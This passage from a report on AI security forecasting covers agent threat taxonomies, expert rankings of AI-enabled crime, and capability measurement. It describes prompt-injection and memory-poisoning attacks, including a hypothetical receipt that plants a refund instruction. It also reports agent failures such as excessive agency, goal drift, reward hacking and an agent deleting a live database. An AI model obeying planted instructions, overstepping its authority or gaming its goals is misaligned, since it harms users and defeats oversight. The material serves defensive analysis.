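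The networking company Cisco published its own taxonomy the same month. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) argues that ATLAS, the NIST taxonomy and the OWASP lists each cover "only slices" of the problem.

### Sorting by layer and by time

These catalogues mostly name types of attack. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that designers can't tell from such lists where to put defences. One label can cover attacks on different parts of a system, and a defence that protects one part may not protect another.

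Chu illustrates this with two real incidents. In one, a tampered tool for sending e-mail secretly copied messages to an outsider. In the other, text in a project's files led GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, to run an attacker's code. Both fall under "insecure plugin design" in an old edition of the OWASP list. A company could have prevented the e-mail leak by checking where its tools came from before installing them. That check would not have helped with Copilot, which needed strict limits on what text in a file could make it do.

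OWASP has since dropped "insecure plugin design", but Chu makes the same objection to "prompt injection", which is still in use. In Chu's mapping, that label covers attacks that each need a different defence: a poisoned collection of documents, a jailbreak that spreads from agent to agent, and machine-generated text that defeats a model's safety training.

Chu instead divides an agent into seven layers, each of which relies on something it doesn't verify. A second dimension groups attacks into four levels by the time between the start of the attack and the harm. Chu sorts 116 papers into the resulting 28 cells, placing some papers in more than one.

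| Layer | What it takes on trust | Harm in the same model call | Same session | Later session | Not tied to sessions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foundation model | Its trained parameters | 13 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Reasoning | Its own chain of reasoning | 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Memory | Whatever it retrieves | 8 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Tool use | What its tools return | 13 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Coordination | Messages from other agents | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
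| Ecosystem | Installed tools, packages and models | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Governance | Logs of what the agent did | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The last column includes backdoors activated by a trigger and gradual changes in behaviour. The counts include papers on defences and tests as well as attacks, so they measure researchers' attention.

The delay makes the attack harder to detect. In a hypothetical case, a customer sends a help-desk agent a receipt with tiny text telling it to remember to approve that customer's future refunds without checks. The agent saves this in its long-term memory. Six weeks later, in another session, it retrieves the note and approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund. Someone checking either session alone would see nothing wrong, because the first log shows a routine ticket and the second a routine refund.

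The six cells for the top three layers and the two longest delays make up 21% of the grid but hold only 9 of the 144 entries, or 6.3%. Chu argues that these neglected cells contain the most severe threats, such as secret collusion between agents and the corruption of long-term memory. The memory example doesn't support the argument well, because memory has its own layer outside those six cells.

The coding rules also favour this result. Chu did all the coding alone and put ambiguous papers in the lower layer and the shorter delay, which moves them away from the corner. This rule may partly explain the one empty cell. A supplier's model with a hidden backdoor could belong there, but it could also count as an attack on the foundation model, which is a lower layer. Chu tested other codings, and the corner's share stayed below 9%, so the shortage of research is probably real even if the exact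 counts aren't reliable.

Chu also offers a proof that a defence that reads only one layer's data can't detect an attack whose payload lies entirely in another. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the defence never receives anything the attack has changed. But a real attack can involve more than one layer. The refund fraud's payload sits in memory, while the money leaves through the refund tool. Requiring a person to approve every refund above $500 would stop the fraud wherever the instruction came from. Knowing which layer holds the payload helps a designer detect an attack early, but restricting what an agent can do may limit the damage from attacks in several layers.

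### Sorting by surface, boundary and property

Baek and colleagues, at Sungkyunkwan University and CSIRO, give each threat several labels instead of one place in a grid. They record which of eight parts of the system (surfaces) the threat affects, which of seven trust boundaries it crosses and which of eight security properties it violates. A fourth label records the arrangements of agents in which researchers have tested the threat, such as a single agent or a supervisor with several workers.

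Three experiments show why sorting attacks by surface or boundary alone isn't enough. AgentDojo, a test environment, measures whether instructions hidden in a tool's output can redirect an agent. AiTM redirected agents by altering the messages between them, and MAMA measured how much private data leaked from one agent to another. Sorting only by surface would group AgentDojo with AiTM, because both concern an agent's reasoning. Sorting only by boundary would group AiTM with MAMA, because both involve messages between agents, even though AiTM is about control and MAMA is about privacy.

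Baek and colleagues also separate the threats researchers have described from those they have tested. They identified 32 families of threat in 66 studies. They also examined 22 experimental studies that had released code, data or other materials. Of these, 16 tested single agents and only six tested groups of agents. Most of the evidence concerned prompts, memory and tools, and much less concerned human oversight or attacks that last across sessions. They stress that these gaps describe their sample, and that other researchers may have done the missing experiments without releasing materials.

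The next table applies the three approaches to the refund fraud.

| Way of sorting | Where the refund fraud belongs | What a designer learns | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack type (OWASP) | Prompt injection, or memory and context poisoning | Which known attacks it resembles | Where to put the defence |
| Layer and delay (Chu) | Arrives through a file, waits in memory, causes harm in a later session | Someone should audit memory across sessions | A precise description of the harm |
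| Surface, boundary and property (Baek and colleagues) | Memory; the boundary with the outside environment; integrity of stored knowledge and of authorised actions | What to test, and which rule the agent broke | The six-week delay |

Boundaries and properties seem a better basis for forecasting than attack types, because an analyst can list them for a product that nobody has attacked yet. A list of attack types grows only after someone has thought of a new attack.

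### Finding attacks that nobody has reported

An analyst can combine these boundaries and properties with evidence labels like those in ATLAS to look for attacks in advance:

1. List the system's components, including the outside services it uses.
2. Mark every trust boundary between them.
3. Draw a table with the boundaries as rows and the security properties as columns.
4. Label each cell "reported" if someone has carried out such an attack, "demonstrated" if researchers have shown that it works, and "empty" otherwise. ("Demonstrated" here combines the two research levels in ATLAS.)
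5. For each empty cell, ask what change to the product would let an attacker reach it.

For example, an assistant that serves one person might read and send e-mail, keep a long-term memory and pay bills. Its components are a model, an e-mail account, a memory and a payment tool. Data or commands pass in both directions between the model and each of the other three, which gives six boundaries. A table with a row for each boundary and a column for each of three properties (confidentiality, integrity and availability) has 18 cells.

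| Boundary | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incoming e-mail to model | A message makes the assistant leak files: **demonstrated** | A message changes the assistant's task: **demonstrated** | A message traps the assistant in a loop: **demonstrated** |
| Model to outgoing e-mail | The e-mail tool copies messages to an outsider: **reported** | The assistant sends messages the user never wanted: **demonstrated** | The provider blocks the account after a flood of messages: **empty** |
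| Model to memory | Another person can read what the assistant saves: **empty** | The assistant saves a false fact: **demonstrated** | Junk fills the memory: **empty** |
| Memory to model | A stored secret turns up in an unrelated reply: **demonstrated** | A planted entry steers a later task: **demonstrated** | Planted entries crowd out real ones: **demonstrated** |
| Model to payment tool | Private details leave in a payment reference: **demonstrated** | Money goes to the wrong person: **demonstrated** | The bank freezes the account after strange payments: **empty** |
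| Payment tool to model | Payment history reaches an attacker: **demonstrated** | Text in a payment record changes the assistant's task: **demonstrated** | False error messages stop payments: **empty** |

One cell is marked "reported", 12 are marked "demonstrated" and five are empty. The reported case is the tampered e-mail tool in Chu's survey. Chu also describes two experiments. In MINJA, attackers used only ordinary queries to plant false memories and succeeded 98.2% of the time. In AgentPoison, more than 80% of attacks worked after attackers tampered with less than 0.1% of the stored material. AgentDojo includes a simulated bank account, and its tests cover the payment cells marked "demonstrated".

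These labels are minimums, because a thorough search would probably find real attacks for some of the demonstrated cells and experiments for some of the empty ones.

Four of the five empty cells concern availability. Chu notes that agents are seldom the main target of attacks meant to shut a service down, and a thief gains little by freezing an account they want to steal from. An empty cell can therefore mean that nobody wants to carry out the attack, that nobody has looked for it, or that the product doesn't yet allow it. A product change gives a clear warning only in the last case.

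The clearest example is the cell for other people reading what the assistant saves, which doesn't apply while the assistant has only one user. If the developer added memory shared by a family or office, one person's medical appointment could appear in an answer to a relative or colleague. Researchers have already shown that bad data can spread between agents through shared memory, so a forecaster could predict a leak with fair confidence.

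The other empty cells depend on how closely the user watches. If the assistant asks before every message and payment, an attacker can't easily make it send thousands of e-mails or make enough unusual payments to concern a bank. If the developer removes those checks, both become possible. An attacker could fill the assistant's memory with junk if it had limited space and began saving notes from every incoming message. False error messages would matter more if the assistant paid the rent on a schedule while the user was on holiday.

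The forecaster can then write a prediction that others can check, such as "If a major provider introduces shared memory for assistants, researchers will demonstrate a leak between its users within 12 months." The prediction depends on a public product announcement, and an ATLAS entry or a published experiment could settle it.

The number of cells depends heavily on the analyst's choices. Adding boundaries for the user and for software suppliers would give 24 cells, and separating immediate from delayed harm would double that to 48. Using all of Baek and colleagues' surfaces, boundaries and properties would give 448 combinations, many of them meaningless. A larger grid isn't necessarily better, because someone has to find evidence for every cell. The number of empty cells also doesn't measure risk.

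The grid can also miss attacks that pass through several cells. Suppose an e-mail plants a false memory, and the assistant later relies on that memory to pay a fraudulent bill. Every cell involved is already labeled "demonstrated", so the grid would show nothing new, even if no one had ever tried the whole sequence. Analysts need to look for untested sequences of filled cells as well as empty cells.

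### Whether taxonomies lead or follow events

Indirect prompt injection is a good example of researchers getting ahead of attackers. Greshake and colleagues described the attack in early 2023 in *Not What You've Signed Up For*. According to Baek and colleagues, Greshake's team tested it on Bing Chat, Copilot and LangChain, a software framework for building LLM applications. The tests covered data theft, unauthorised actions and compromises that persisted after the first attack. At the time, few assistants could read private e-mail or act for their users, so the serious damage was still a prediction.

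A serious case in a widely used product came more than two years later, in June 2025, with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot for office work that let an attacker extract data through hidden instructions. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* notes that the victim didn't need to click on anything. Researchers discovered the flaw, and no theft was known, so the gap between the original paper and the first real losses was probably longer. NIST's taxonomy had a category for indirect prompt injection by March 2025, before EchoLeak but well after the original paper.

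This example was chosen because the prediction came true. Researchers demonstrate many attacks that criminals never take up, and a fair test would count those too.

Industry taxonomies more often follow events. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that OWASP designed the entries in its agent list to respond to risks that incidents had already revealed. In their announcement, they name a case for six of the ten categories, including EchoLeak for hijacked goals. The other four, such as cascading failures, have none and may be closer to predictions. In February 2026, MITRE also responded to events by investigating attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and mapping them to ATLAS techniques to find which ones attackers most depended on (MITRE, 2026).

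Cisco took longer to react. It launched the first version of its taxonomy on 16 December 2025, according to Axios' *Cisco lays out new framework for securing AI* (2025). Nine months later, Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* announced a new top-level category, Agentic Autonomy Failures, for agents that go wrong without any outside instruction. It has three parts:

- **Excessive agency:** the agent exceeds the authority it has.
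- **Goal drift:** the agent replaces its task with another or gradually abandons its limits.
- **Reward hacking:** the agent makes its work look successful without doing what its user wanted.

Cisco gives two cases as evidence that these failures are real: a coding agent deleted a company's live database in July 2025, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The first version had no separate category for such failures, though it came out five months after the deletion. Cisco added one about 14 months after the deletion and two months after the attack.

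OWASP was quicker, and its December 2025 list already included rogue agents, with the same database deletion as the example. The category followed that incident but came seven months before the Hugging Face attack. Updating a taxonomy after a small incident can still give warning of a larger one, provided the update comes quickly.

OWASP and Cisco classify the deletion differently, though, so counts based on their taxonomies aren't comparable. OWASP uses it as an example of a rogue agent, while Cisco puts it under excessive agency, a term OWASP uses for a different entry in its LLM list.

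Cisco has tried to clarify the boundaries between its own categories. If a user, an attacker, a tool or a document introduced the agent's new aim, the case belongs under Goal Hijacking. It counts as goal drift only if nobody can identify an outside instruction. This rule is sensible, but if the logs are incomplete, an attack that nobody traced will look like drift. Cisco has also written a detailed specification for each category, with examples of what does and doesn't belong, and has AI models apply it because no human can remember so many details.

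### The problem with fixed categories

A fixed taxonomy can mislead people in a fast-changing field. Analysts tend to put a new kind of event into the nearest old category, where its novelty is easy to miss. Distinctions that once seemed natural can also become hard to apply. The first version of Cisco's taxonomy separated prompt injection from jailbreaks, but researchers disagreed about which was which in the hardest cases, which made automatic detection less reliable. The second version combines them under Goal Hijacking and distinguishes them at a lower level.

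The usual reply is that these taxonomies change as new versions come out. MITRE updates ATLAS every month, and Cisco made large changes to its taxonomy after nine months. NIST also intends to revise its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), though more slowly. In June 2025, the agency acknowledged on the report's web page that the attack index contained an error, and it left the correction to a future edition.

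New versions of a taxonomy help people classify current attacks, but they can make trends harder to follow. OWASP's code LLM07 stood for insecure plugin design in an early edition, system prompt leakage in 2025 and misinformation in 2026, so a graph of "LLM07 incidents" over those years would be meaningless. Cisco's merger of two categories is easier to handle because an analyst can add the old counts together. If a later version splits a category, someone has to reread every old incident in it to decide where each one belongs.

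Analysts can avoid much of this work by recording the basic facts of each incident alongside its label: what the attacker controlled, which boundary the data crossed, which property failed and how long the harm took. They can then sort the same incidents again under any new version. OWASP's 2026 list also helps by stating which versions of nine other frameworks it refers to. Forecasters should likewise include the version when they cite a category, writing "LLM07:2026" if they mean misinformation.

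## Ranking the categories by expert judgement

A taxonomy can distinguish deepfake fraud from data poisoning, but it can't show which one a police force or company should prepare for first. Incident counts are a poor guide because they include only past attacks that someone reported. Analysts therefore usually ask experts, then combine their opinions into a single ranking. The method used to combine them can change which risk ranks first.

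### Sorting crimes on a fixed grid

In February 2019, University College London (UCL) brought together 31 people for two days to consider how criminals and terrorists might use AI over the next 15 years. Fourteen came from universities, ten from the public sector and seven from private companies. The organisers had collected possible crimes from research, news and fiction, and participants could add their own. These could include acts that weren't yet illegal, since laws could change.

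The delegates worked in six groups and judged each crime on four qualities:

- **Harm:** the damage to victims or society, supposing the crime succeeds.
- **Profit:** how far the criminal achieves their aim, which could be money, terror or someone's ruined reputation.
- **Achievability:** how feasible the crime is, given the technology, data and engineering it needs.
- **Defeatability:** how hard it is to prevent, detect or make unprofitable. The name is confusing, because a high score means that the crime is difficult to defeat.

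For each quality, a group had a grid of 16 squares in seven columns of 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The delegates wrote the crimes on sticky notes and moved them around until they agreed. The organisers then scored the columns from −3 to +3.

This technique, a simplified form of Q-sorting, stops a group from calling everything severe. It also avoids long arguments about the order of the middling crimes. But it assumes that few crimes are extreme and most are average. If a group had thought five crimes were equally disastrous, it would still have had to spread them over three columns. The scores are also relative, so the top score for harm doesn't show how much harm the crime would do.

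### Why the organisers used a minimum

The organisers averaged the groups' results and rescaled them so that each quality had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. They then combined the four numbers:

score = min[achievability + defeatability, harm + profit]

The first sum represents how likely criminals are to succeed, and the second represents how bad the result would be. The crime's score is the lower of the two. The table below uses invented numbers to compare this method with adding everything up.

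| Invented crime | Achievability + defeatability | Harm + profit | Total | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Petty scam that nobody can stop | 1.5 + 1.5 = 3.0 | −1.0 + 0.5 = −0.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Deliberate stock market crash | −1.5 + 0.0 = −1.5 | 2.0 + 1.5 = 3.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 |
| Fraud with a cloned voice | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.0 = 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The voice fraud has the lowest total but the highest minimum. A crime can have a high total because it is easy, even if its consequences are trivial, or because it would be catastrophic, even if it is nearly impossible. It has a high minimum only if it is both fairly likely and fairly serious. Risk analysts often multiply likelihood by impact for the same reason, but that wouldn't work with these scores because two negative scores would give a positive product.

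The minimum ignores the higher sum. A crime with sums of 1 for both likelihood and impact ties with a crime that is just as likely but has an impact of 4, which is a serious omission for a government worried about rare disasters. Qualities can also still offset each other within each sum. For example, a crime that hardly anyone could commit gets an average likelihood if it would be very hard to stop.

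### What the delegates worried about

Six crimes ended up in the group of highest concern. Audio and video impersonation came first.

| Crime | Harm | Profit | Achievability | Difficulty of defeating it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audio and video impersonation | High | High, but the lowest of its four ratings | High | High |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | High | Moderate | High | Low |
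| Tailored phishing | Just above average | High | High | High |
| Disrupting AI-controlled systems | High | High | Lower | High |
| Large-scale blackmail | Average | High | Fairly low | High |
| AI-written fake news | Above average | Below average | Above average | Above average |

The delegates were most concerned about crimes that could affect many people at once. They ranked AI-assisted stalking in the lowest group because each case harms one person, although the organisers stressed that such crimes can be extremely damaging. They ranked data poisoning in the middle because they thought trusted sources of data would be hard to tamper with.

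The organisers suggested that the best targets for intervention might be crimes that are very harmful but relatively easy to defeat, so a high ranking alone doesn't make a crime a spending priority. Driverless vehicles, for example, ranked high, and the barriers and traffic restrictions that already stop human drivers should work against them too.

The data can't support much more than these broad groups of crimes. Six groups of delegates were too few to analyse in detail how opinions varied. The published results describe 20 crimes but give ratings for only 18, and each grid had room for only 16, so apparently no group rated the full list. The crimes also differed in scope, and the delegates had to compare the "profit" of a terrorist attack with that of an embezzlement. The organisers called their weighting of the four qualities only broadly indicative.

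Current events probably influenced the results as well. During the workshop, news broke of a text generator that its creators thought might be too dangerous to release, and the organisers cite it as evidence that fake news is highly achievable. They also acknowledge that worries about election interference and disinformation shaped the discussions, and that some of these worries might be temporary.

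### Rating threats without a grid

In *The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations*, Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues (2023) used the same four qualities, but they considered only threats to organisations and ranked capabilities rather than whole crimes. They identified 32 capabilities from published research, such as using AI to guess passwords or hide malware. They then asked 35 experts, 19 from industry and government and 16 from universities, to rate each capability from 1 to 7 on each quality.

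The experts didn't have to spread out their answers, so they could call every capability severe. Mirsky and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and calculated:

threat = harm × ½(profit + achievability) ÷ defeatability

Here, high defeatability means that an attack is easy to stop, the opposite of its meaning in the UCL study. Copying numbers from one study into the other's formula would make the ranking badly wrong.

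Suppose a capability scores 0.75 each for harm, profit and achievability, and 0.5 for defeatability. Its threat score is 0.75 × 0.75 ÷ 0.5, or about 1.1. If defeatability falls to 0.25, the threat score doubles to about 2.3, and if it rises to 0.75, the threat score drops to 0.75. Because the formula divides by defeatability, small disagreements about the defeatability of the hardest attacks to stop can move those attacks far up or down the list.

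Mirsky and colleagues treat any score above 1 as a significant threat because, they reason, a threat can score that high only if the attacker's motivation (the average of profit and achievability) exceeds the defender's ability to stop the attack. This comparison is valid only if 0.5 on one scale equals 0.5 on the other, and nothing in the survey establishes this. The order of the threats is therefore probably more informative than the cut-off.

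By this measure, 19 of the 32 capabilities were significant. Impersonation ranked first, followed by spear phishing, phishing campaigns, building fake personas and finding software vulnerabilities. The UCL grid could not have produced this result, because only six of its 16 squares were above the middle column.

The top four capabilities all involve deceiving people. This is partly because of how Mirsky and colleagues divided the subject, since UCL's single category of tailored phishing overlaps with at least two of them. Splitting one risk into several categories can give it more of the top places in a ranking without making the risk any greater.

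The two rankings differ most on software. Finding vulnerabilities came fifth in the survey, while UCL placed its nearest equivalent, cyberattacks that use machine learning to probe many systems at once, only in the middle group. Vehicles and fake news are missing from the survey because they were outside its scope.

Academics and practitioners also disagreed. Both groups ranked impersonation first. Academics ranked fooling biometric checks, such as face recognition, second, but it wasn't in the practitioners' top ten. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that academics know how easily such systems fail, while practitioners know how few organisations depend on them. If so, the two groups were answering slightly different questions, and averaging their scores hides this difference.

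The surveyed experts also judged that AI would help attackers most with the first three of ATT&CK's 14 tactics: reconnaissance, resource development and initial access. Attackers can prepare and test these outside the victim's network, where nobody is watching for them.

There are good reasons not to read much into the exact positions. The form had 204 questions and took about 30 to 60 minutes, or 9 to 18 seconds per question. At least six of the organisations that supplied participants also employed members of the research team. A 2021 draft, based on only 22 experts, had a different order. Practitioners ranked reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its compiled form) as their top worry in the draft, but sixth in the final version. The theft of AI models fell from third place overall to eighth, although the final text still describes it as one of the top three.

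Impersonation stayed first throughout, as it had been for UCL's delegates. The agreement is some evidence that the concern was widely shared, but both studies used the same criteria, and frauds with cloned voices had been in the news by the time of the second. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) mentions another study of professionals who test companies' defences by attacking them, which also highlighted machine learning's potential for phishing.

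### Putting probabilities on judgements

Neither exercise estimated the chance that any attack would happen. British intelligence analysts do this with a fixed vocabulary, the probability yardstick. According to the UK government, Defence Intelligence developed the original version in the early 2000s. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the current terms:

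| Term | Approximate probability |
| --- | --- |
| Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts use words because most of their judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. The ranges stop readers from interpreting the words in their own ways. "Realistic possibility", for example, means a 40% to 50% chance, though it might sound much less likely. The NCSC used that phrase in 2024 to describe how AI might help the most capable states build malware and exploits.

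The word "unlikely", by contrast, can lead readers to underestimate a risk. In May 2025, the NCSC judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks "unlikely" by 2027. On the yardstick, that means a chance of roughly one in four to one in three, which is too high for a hospital or power company to ignore.

Analysts also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, depending on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis and how quickly the situation is changing. Confidence is separate from probability. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and someone who has never seen it might both say heads has a 50% chance, but only the second should change their estimate after ten tosses. The UK government's *PHIA common analytical standards* also tell analysts to distinguish judgements based on evidence from those based only on assumptions.

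The yardstick makes individual judgements clearer, but sorting them by probability gives a poor ranking of risks, because vague predictions tend to rank highest. The NCSC's 2025 assessment says that AI will "almost certainly" continue to make parts of cyber intrusions more effective and efficient. Almost any improvement would make that true. The prediction about fully automated attacks gets a lower probability because it is much more specific, though such attacks could do far more damage.

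More recent judgements vary in the same way. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) calls it "highly likely" that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports the agency's narrower judgement that by 2028 attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical national infrastructure. The second judgement has a lower probability but is more useful to someone running a water company, because it identifies the equipment at risk and gives a date.

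Analysts also need to consider impact to rank risks properly. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) explains how officials do this for Britain's National Risk Register. For a malicious risk, they weigh the attackers' intent and capability against the target's vulnerability to estimate the chance of a reasonable worst case, which they express on the yardstick. They score impact separately across seven areas, such as human welfare and essential services, and plot both scores on a matrix. Each step up the likelihood axis is about five times as likely as the one below it.

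Unlike the UCL formula, the matrix shows likelihood and impact separately, so a rare catastrophe and a common nuisance appear in different corners. However, its likelihood scores are easy to misread, because officials estimate malicious risks over two years and other risks over five. A 5% chance of a cyberattack and a 5% chance of a flood get the same likelihood score, but the cyberattack is about two and a half times as likely in any one year.

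### Splitting a threat into linked parts

A single probability for "AI-enabled phishing" is hard to question or update because nobody can see what went into it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using Bayesian networks instead in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. The paper, published in January by a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, describes how to split a threat into measurable variables and link them with probabilities.

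Each variable is a node with a few possible states, such as "strong" and "weak" for an email filter. An arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the probabilities of the second. Analysts build the network in four steps:

1. Break the threat down into variables and decide which ones influence which.
2. Give each starting node a probability for each of its states.
3. Give every other node a probability for each combination of states that could influence it.
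4. Enter new evidence, and let the software recalculate the rest.

The numbers can come from tests of AI models, incident records, studies of employees or expert opinion. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate like a small imaginary data set, whose size depends on the expert's confidence. As real data accumulates, it outweighs the estimate.

The following example has four nodes: the quality of a phishing message, the strength of the company's filter, whether the message reaches an inbox, and whether the employee clicks. The numbers are invented. At the start, 40% of messages are convincing and half the filters are strong.

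| Message | Filter | Chance of reaching the inbox | Chance of a click if it arrives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convincing | Strong | 20% | 20% |
| Convincing | Weak | 80% | 20% |
| Clumsy | Strong | 10% | 5% |
| Clumsy | Weak | 70% | 5% |

Out of 1,000 messages, 400 are convincing. Of these, 200 arrive, and employees click on 40. Of the 600 clumsy messages, 240 arrive, and employees click on 12. Employees click on 52 messages in total, so a message has a 5.2% chance of succeeding.

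Now suppose tests show that cheap models have become much better at writing, and analysts raise their estimate of the share of convincing messages to 80%. The same calculation gives 84 clicks. If every company also installed a strong filter, the number would drop to 33, which is lower than before the models improved. A defender can work this out without waiting for a year of incident reports.

Investigators can also use the network to work backwards from an event to its most probable cause. If an employee has clicked on a message, the chance that it was convincing is 40 out of 52, or 77%, compared with 40% before anyone knew about the click.

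Some real figures are available for such nodes. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which automated spear phishing got 54% of recipients to click, about the same as human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. They also cite a count of 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, four times as many as five years earlier. The second figure is harder to use because such trends may have causes unrelated to AI, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out.

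Jackson and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the method. Security companies may exaggerate a threat to sell products, which would bias the inputs. Attackers may adopt a method that has no node in the network, so somebody has to keep revising the structure as well as the numbers. Nobody has a standard way to convert a model's test score into a probability of harm. They built only small illustrative networks, so the proposal is still closer to a research plan than a working forecast.

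Like the quantified pathways of Murray and colleagues, a network lets people who disagree about the total find which part they disagree on. A survey score doesn't show this. A network still depends on expert judgement, because someone has to choose the nodes and arrows, and software will calculate a precise answer even if that structure is bad.

### How attention to new attacks can hide gradual change

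Jackson and colleagues also warn against concentrating on spectacular new abilities, as many companies do when they set capability thresholds. One of Meta's thresholds describes AI taking over a fully patched corporate network from start to finish. Analysts who watch only for that could miss AI steadily improving attackers' everyday techniques. In the invented network above, clicks rise by more than 60% without any new type of attack, and a test for full automation would not detect the increase. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the parts of a threat together and linking each part to several scenarios.

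Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, made a similar point when he launched the agency's annual report in November. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Horne saw the danger in old vulnerabilities that attackers could now find and exploit on a huge scale, rather than in new ways to attack. Software makers were already fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, although experts had not yet observed a matching rise in attacks. Someone tracking only incidents would therefore have missed the warning that the discovery of flaws provided.

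The opposite mistake is possible too. In January, Jackson and colleagues described full compromises of well-defended networks as "currently low-probability", which may already be out of date. By December, the NCSC wrote of a "major step change" in AI's offensive cyber capability. Analysts who use a forecasting network can track both kinds of change, because one node for a model's skill at finding flaws can feed into the nodes for routine break-ins and fully automated attacks. They would need to revise that shared node far more often than anyone repeats an expert survey.

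## Measuring and projecting capability in a category

Forecasters can't survey experts every time a company releases a model, so they also test the models directly and extrapolate from the results. They have done this most thoroughly for hacking, largely because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation, has tested the cyber skills of leading models since 2023. Before such tests existed, forecasters had to judge from the nature of a task whether AI would soon be able to do it.

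### A rule from 2018

In a side note to their 2018 report, Brundage and colleagues listed four signs that AI would do well at a task:

- A perfect mathematical model or simulation of the task exists.
- Short-term signals show whether the system is making progress.
- There is abundant data on people doing the task successfully.
- The task doesn't require common sense or a broad understanding of the world.

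The four conditions are joined with "or", so a task needs to meet only one of them. This rule fits the successes of the time. For example, a computer can simulate the board game Go perfectly, and every finished game has a clear result.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released from 2022 to October 2025, and its results can be used to test the rule against later progress. The yes and no answers in this table are judgement calls.

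| Task | Perfect simulation | Quick feedback | Abundant human data | Little common sense | Later progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apprentice-level hacking challenges | Yes | Yes | Some | Mostly | Success rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in 2025 |
| Software tasks that take an expert an hour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not always | Success rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025 |
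| Open-ended biology questions | No | No | Yes | No | Models overtook experts with PhDs in 2024 |
| Advice on failed lab experiments | No | No | Little | No | Models became up to 90% better than human experts |
| Designing a ring of DNA from start to finish | No | Partly | Some | No | Models still struggled in 2025 |

The rule correctly picks out software and hacking. But it misses lab advice, which has none of the four signs even though models now beat experts at it. This is probably because developers in 2018 usually trained a separate system for each task. A language model learns from text about almost everything, so it can pick up a skill even if nobody deliberately collected data for it.

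The word "or" also lets almost any task that people have written about at length qualify under the rule. The rule doesn't specify dates or an order.

The 2018 rule is more useful for comparing tasks within a category. An attacker's program either gets into a test machine or it doesn't, so a developer can let a model practise repeatedly with instant feedback. A human defender who has spotted an intruder may give no sign of it for days. The rule therefore predicts that AI should learn to break in sooner than it learns to stay hidden from people.

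Brundage and colleagues also warned against expecting rapid progress on any particular task. They noted that researchers often choose a task because it is tractable, so fast progress on popular tasks is less significant than it looks. Modern capability tests have the same bias because most use tasks that software can score automatically.

### How the time horizon method works

Test scores are awkward to project because a percentage can't rise above 100. In March 2025, METR published a method that avoids this by expressing a model's ability as the length of task it can complete. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure:

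1. **Collect tasks.** METR's current set has 228, mostly in software engineering. Each comes with a program that decides whether an attempt succeeded.
2. **Time people on them.** About four engineers usually attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the influence of one very slow person. For 29% of tasks it had too few valid times and used an expert's value instead.
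3. **Run the model.** The model attempts each task several times without help. METR records only success or failure, and ignores how long the model took.
4. **Fit a curve.** The curve relates the model's chance of success to the human time.
5. **Choose a reliability level.** The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses that level, usually 50% or 80%.
6. **Repeat this for many models.** A plot of their horizons against their release dates shows the trend.

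METR's original curve has this form:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time a human takes to do the task. A more capable model has a higher α, while β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, which succeeds at task lengths of about 55 minutes with 50% reliability and 20 minutes with 80%. Those two points determine the whole curve and imply a β of about 0.95, which means that each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success to about 39% of their previous value. The odds are even at 55 minutes, so at 110 minutes they are 0.39 to 1, a 28% chance.

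The right reliability level depends on the attack. A 28% success rate may be enough for a criminal who can try the same trick on thousands of companies. A spy who would lose access after one mistake needs a rate much closer to 100%, and the same model has a far shorter horizon at that rate.

Equal multiples on this scale don't always mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data for 26 models, allowing the relation between human time and difficulty to curve. They found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, then rises steadily. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

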